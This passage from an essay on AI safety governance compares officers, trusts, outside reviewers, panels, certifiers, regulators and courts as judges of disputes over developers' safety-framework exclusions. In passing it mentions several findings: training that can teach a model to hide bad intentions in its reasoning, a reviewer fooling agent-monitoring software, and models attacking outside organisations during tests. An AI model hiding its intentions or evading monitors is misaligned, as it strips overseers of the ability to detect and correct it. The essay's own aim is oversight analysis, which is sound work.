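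Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report, and it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". In effect, the report excluded the platforms without anyone deciding to exclude them. Trustees could not have learned this from a briefing, because the people briefing them did not know. An outside reviewer who asked for a list of every route to the models might have found the omission. This is a reason for the Trust to order reviews routinely, without waiting until it suspects a problem.

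The Trust had held this power for less than four months when the August report came out, and the trustees may have had good private reasons to wait. Its more basic weakness as an adjudicator is that outsiders have no right to bring it a case, and it has no stated power to overrule the officer's reading of a clause. It doesn't control the text of the policy either, since the board approves changes and only has to consult the Trust.

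### Reviewers whom the developer selects

Anthropic's rules for choosing external reviewers are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company. Anthropic should avoid a firm whose success depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

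However, the policy requires a review only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that public readers cannot properly assess its conclusions. The outside party that checks Anthropic's procedures each year could find that Anthropic had failed to consult the Trust about a new exclusion, but would not decide whether the exclusion was reasonable.

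A reviewer can get a developer to revise its safety report, as METR did with Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure on the model was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR listed 23 problems in an earlier draft and 12 in the published review.

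Reviewers can also question which threats a company has left out. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence mainly concerned whether Opus 4.6 could replace entry-level AI researchers at Anthropic. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers raised two objections about scope:

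- Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for every other field, without arguing that models would automate it before they automated, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument.
- Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.

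METR also found the evidence weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so the result would have been unanimous and reassuring even if every employee had put the chance at 40%. Five employees first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. One never directly answered the question again, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of such automation.

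Anthropic's sabotage risk report listed the assumptions under which its conclusions would also apply to later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage.

The main objection to selected reviewers is that they depend on the developer. Anthropic could veto publication of the review on automated research. It did not use the veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. A dishonest developer could probably have misled METR in 2025. METR tried to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees, but had interviewed only one when it published, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

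Access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the reviewers access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved which confidential evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, "had no editorial control". One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. Such a test is much better evidence than a questionnaire, but METR has no power beyond publishing its findings, and the developer decides what to do about them.

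### A standing panel for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not have sole authority over whether a reported AI flaw is real, especially if nobody else can verify it. Under their proposal, a user submits examples of a model's behaviour and explains how they conflict with the developer's published account of the model's purpose and limits. The developer may reject the report because the examples don't support it, it is out of scope, or the sample is unrepresentative. The user can appeal against any rejection to an independent panel. The panel can ask the developer for confidential data and examine it in private, so the developer can defend itself without publishing trade secrets.

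The proposal also allows the scope to widen. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something its developer did not plan for, that use becomes eligible for reports. Cattell and colleagues do not set the threshold. Suppose it is 5% of users, and 12% ask a model about drug doses even though its developer has excluded medical advice. The panel would count this as a common use, assess how serious and widespread the harm is, and ask the developer what it can technically do. The panel could then bring the problem into scope or recommend changes to the documentation. It could also decide that the public should know about the problem even if it stays out of scope.

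This would let outsiders challenge an exclusion itself, while most other procedures let them dispute only its wording. A similar rule could apply to attackers. For example, infostealers might have come into scope for browsers once the number of thefts passed an agreed threshold. The rule would not suit the most serious AI risks, because nobody should wait for biological weapons attacks to become common.

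A panel of this kind judges a model largely against what the developer has written, so a developer that writes little is hard to fault. Cattell and colleagues themselves found the documentation of one model from Mistral, a French developer, too sparse for the process. The panel would also have no legal power over a developer that refused to take part.

They planned to test the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with independent experts settling disputes. McGregor and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *To Err is AI*. 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports deserved payment and what to change in the model's documentation. The event is good evidence that outsiders can get a willing developer to correct a model's documentation, but weak evidence about independent adjudication,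 because the developer's own representatives made these decisions.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with an earlier step, getting a report to someone who will accept it. Its survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents found that they accepted different kinds of problem, often without making clear which, and that only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers then built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that accepts every kind of flaw. Users must fill in only six fields and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases.

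If one developer considers a report sent through FLARE-AI out of scope, another recipient may still act on it. But FLARE-AI does not rule on the reports it passes on. Longpre and colleagues call it a tool for coordination and acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgements. A panel could use such reports to see which exclusions cause the most trouble.

### Certifiers and auditors

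A certifier checks a company against a standard that somebody else wrote. The standard could define an insider as anyone with authorised access to the model weights, regardless of who employs that person. Every developer that wanted the certificate would have to use that definition, and customers could compare the results.

The certificates that AI companies hold today can't show whether excluding a particular threat is reasonable. Anthropic has one under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, and describes its certifications as independent validation of its risk frameworks. But this standard covers how an organisation manages AI, such as whether it assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. The company defines which of its activities the certified system covers, and the standard doesn't list the attackers that a model developer must withstand.

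A more specific standard could start from RAND's five security levels. An auditor could then test whether a company met level 3, which covers insiders. Whoever wrote the standard would still have to decide who the likely attackers are. The NSA's profile for Windows 2000 was also an outside standard, and it assumed a much less hostile environment than most buyers had.

Developers usually pay their auditors and can hire different ones next time. This matters more when auditors judge whether a safety argument is "strong" than when they check something precise, such as who must approve access to the weights. Anthropic's policy nevertheless suggests that auditors and standards organisations could judge such arguments until better arrangements exist.

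### A regulator

A regulator can demand evidence and punish a company that withholds it, which other officials often can't do. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic for more information about incidents in which its models had attacked outside organisations during tests. They called the company's unwillingness to provide information they had already requested "deeply concerning", and asked whether it would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's, with METR's findings in full. Individual members of Congress can't compel an answer by letter, whereas the European Commission can now fine a developer that doesn't supply what it requests.

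The main objection is that regulators may lack the expertise and political support to use their powers well. Another is that a regulator decides whether a company's protections satisfy the law, which may not settle what the company promised its users. California is an exception, because its law requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

A mistaken ruling by a regulator can also affect a whole industry. An unreasonable demand from an auditor costs one client money, but the same demand from the Commission could change how every large developer operates in Europe. This is a good reason to have hearings and appeals, although they slow the regulator down.

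### Courts and the Merck case

Insurers also promise protection and list exceptions, and courts have long experience with disputes about those exceptions. In June 2017 NotPetya, destructive malware that the American and British governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine and disabled thousands of computers at Merck, an American drug company. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

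A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The courts applied these rules:

1. The policyholder shows that the loss falls within the general promise of cover.
2. The insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies.
3. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and if the wording is truly ambiguous, they usually prefer the policyholder's reading to that of the insurer that drafted it.

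Using this approach, the appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian company. The trial judge also noted that insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years and had not changed the clause. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's Supreme Court could hear the case.

The reasoning also applies to safety claims. The company that drafts an exclusion can easily make it clear, and it should not benefit from leaving it vague. Under such a rule, Valve could not have used an exclusion about dropping files to reject an attack that involved no file operations.

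But Merck had a contract it had paid for, and most people who rely on an AI safety framework don't, so a court might not apply the same rule or even let them sue. Courts also tend to apply the rule less strictly when both sides had lawyers and negotiated the wording. Merck's final settlement came six and a half years after the attack. Anthropic published six new versions of its policy in the 14 months to July 2026, so a court that took as long would be interpreting a text the company had replaced years before.

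Other adjudicators, such as an officer, a reviewer or a panel, could adopt the rule without the delay by announcing that they will treat a threat as covered unless the developer has clearly excluded it.

### The insider question, put to each candidate

This comparison treats Anthropic's May 2025 clause as if it were still in force and assumes each candidate has the powers it has now or would have under current proposals. Habryka's dispute with Anthropic depended on a question of meaning, whether "insider" included people at the cloud companies, and a question of fact, whether Anthropic's protections would stop a team with physical access to the machines.

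The officer could decide what the disputed wording means within days, but might need a few weeks to establish the facts. A single published decision would have been more useful to Habryka than the informal replies he got in 2025, even if he disliked it.

The Trust could ask for a briefing and then request a review of the security section of a Risk Report. These reports appear every three to six months, and reviewers have about 30 days, so an answer might take one to seven months. The Trust could then press the board to change the clause, but it couldn't give a binding interpretation of the old one.

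A reviewer like METR could read the unredacted report and question Anthropic's security staff. The cloud companies would not have to cooperate, so the reviewer might see their contracts but not their data centres. METR took about ten weeks to review the 2025 report and about nine to review the section on automated research, so two or three months seems realistic for a review of this dispute. The reviewer could publish a finding that the clause did not exclude people at cloud companies, but Anthropic could reject that finding.

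Cattell and colleagues designed their panel for examples of a model's behaviour, and this dispute involves none. A panel with a broader remit could decide the question of meaning from public documents, perhaps in a month or two, by asking how an informed reader would have understood the policy in May 2025. To decide the question of fact, it would depend on what Anthropic agreed to show it.

A certifier would apply the definition of an insider in its own standard rather than interpret Anthropic's footnote. It would then check access records, contracts and approval procedures, which would probably take several months. If the standard used CISA's broad definition, people with authorised access at the cloud companies would count as insiders. Anthropic would then have to protect against them, whereas under its own clause the same definition meant that it did not.

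The European Commission could demand the contracts and ask whether Anthropic's security goal was adequate under the AI Act. Its ruling might make the footnote irrelevant. In early December 2026, the Commission was still assessing replies about incidents the companies had disclosed in the summer, so a decision on insiders would probably take a year or more.

A court could obtain the most evidence. It could order Anthropic to hand over drafts and access records, and could seek more from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If it followed the reasoning in Merck's case, it would probably find that Anthropic had not clearly excluded the cloud companies' staff. But the case could take years, and under California's law only the Attorney General could bring it.

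Only the question of fact requires confidential information to answer. Two people with no access to Anthropic's systems could have read the policy and given a neutral opinion on what "insider" means within weeks, which is roughly what Habryka proposed when he offered to bet on a third party's reading. Anthropic could then have asked a reviewer with access to examine the protections. Splitting the dispute would have cost little and required no new law.

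The table compares the candidates on the six criteria. The times are rough estimates for the insider question, based on the comparisons above.

| Candidate | Independent of the developer? | Access to confidential evidence | Technical skill | Time | Can it bind the developer? | Can an outsider bring a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's officer | No | Nearly complete | High | Days to weeks | Yes, within the company | No |
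| Board or trust | Partly | Through briefings and reviews | Can call on reviewers | 1 to 7 months | Only on some decisions | No |
| Selected reviewers | Mostly, but the developer chooses them | Extensive, by agreement | High | 2 to 3 months | No | No |
| Standing panel (proposed) | Yes | On request | Depends on its members | 1 to 2 months for the meaning | Only if developers agree | Yes |
| Certifier | Partly, since the developer pays | Enough for the audit | Best on procedures | Several months, once a standard exists | Can withhold a certificate | Complaints only |
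| Regulator | Yes, but exposed to politics | Can demand it | Limited by staff and money | A year or more | Yes | Rarely |
| Court | Yes | Can order disclosure | From expert witnesses | Years | Yes | Only with a right to sue |

### The case for leaving the choice with developers

Developers have good arguments for keeping these decisions to themselves. They know their own systems, and an outsider who misunderstands one may demand a protection that does nothing. A bad ruling can also take engineers away from more serious threats.

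Recent events weaken this argument. Anthropic had better access to its human feedback platforms than anyone else but overlooked them for eleven months. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Outsiders sometimes know more than the developer about how people are using its systems, though the developer may know most about how those systems should work.

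Secrecy is a more persistent problem. An adjudicator that learns how a company protects its model weights becomes another possible source of leaks. Anthropic had similar worries about its own staff. In July 2026 it stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all employees with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200. A large panel with full access could make theft easier, which is another reason to decide questions of meaning from public documents where possible.

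The most serious worry is that harsh rulings would lead developers to promise less. After Merck's first victory, Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Buyers got clearer wording but less cover. AI developers can cut their promises more easily than insurers can cut cover, because nobody pays developers for the promises in a safety framework. Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and Europe built on these voluntary frameworks. If early critics had been able to impose heavy penalties for every ambiguous clause, companies might have written fewer commitments for lawmakers to use.

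A weaker promise does not always mean weaker protection, though. Suppose a company has ten protections against theft and promises to maintain eight of them. After a harsh ruling, it keeps all ten but promises only four. Its models are as safe as before, but it could now drop six protections without breaking its promise. The public has less assurance that the protections will last, which matters most when competition gives the company a reason to cut costs.

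Adjudicators can also limit this effect by starting with mild remedies, such as requiring a published correction, and keeping heavier penalties for companies that repeat the fault or deliberately mislead people. Legal minimums, such as the European list of risks and attackers, limit how far a company can narrow its claims.

thezvi makes a related point about changing the rules. If developers can never loosen their rules, they will never write strict ones, so they need some freedom to revise them. But he thinks the bar for loosening a rule should be much higher than it is now, particularly when a company is responding to a pending event. An adjudicator could apply the same distinction to exclusions. Developers would remain free to choose and revise them for future models, but would have to judge a model that is ready for release by the text as an outsider would have read it before the problem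 arose.
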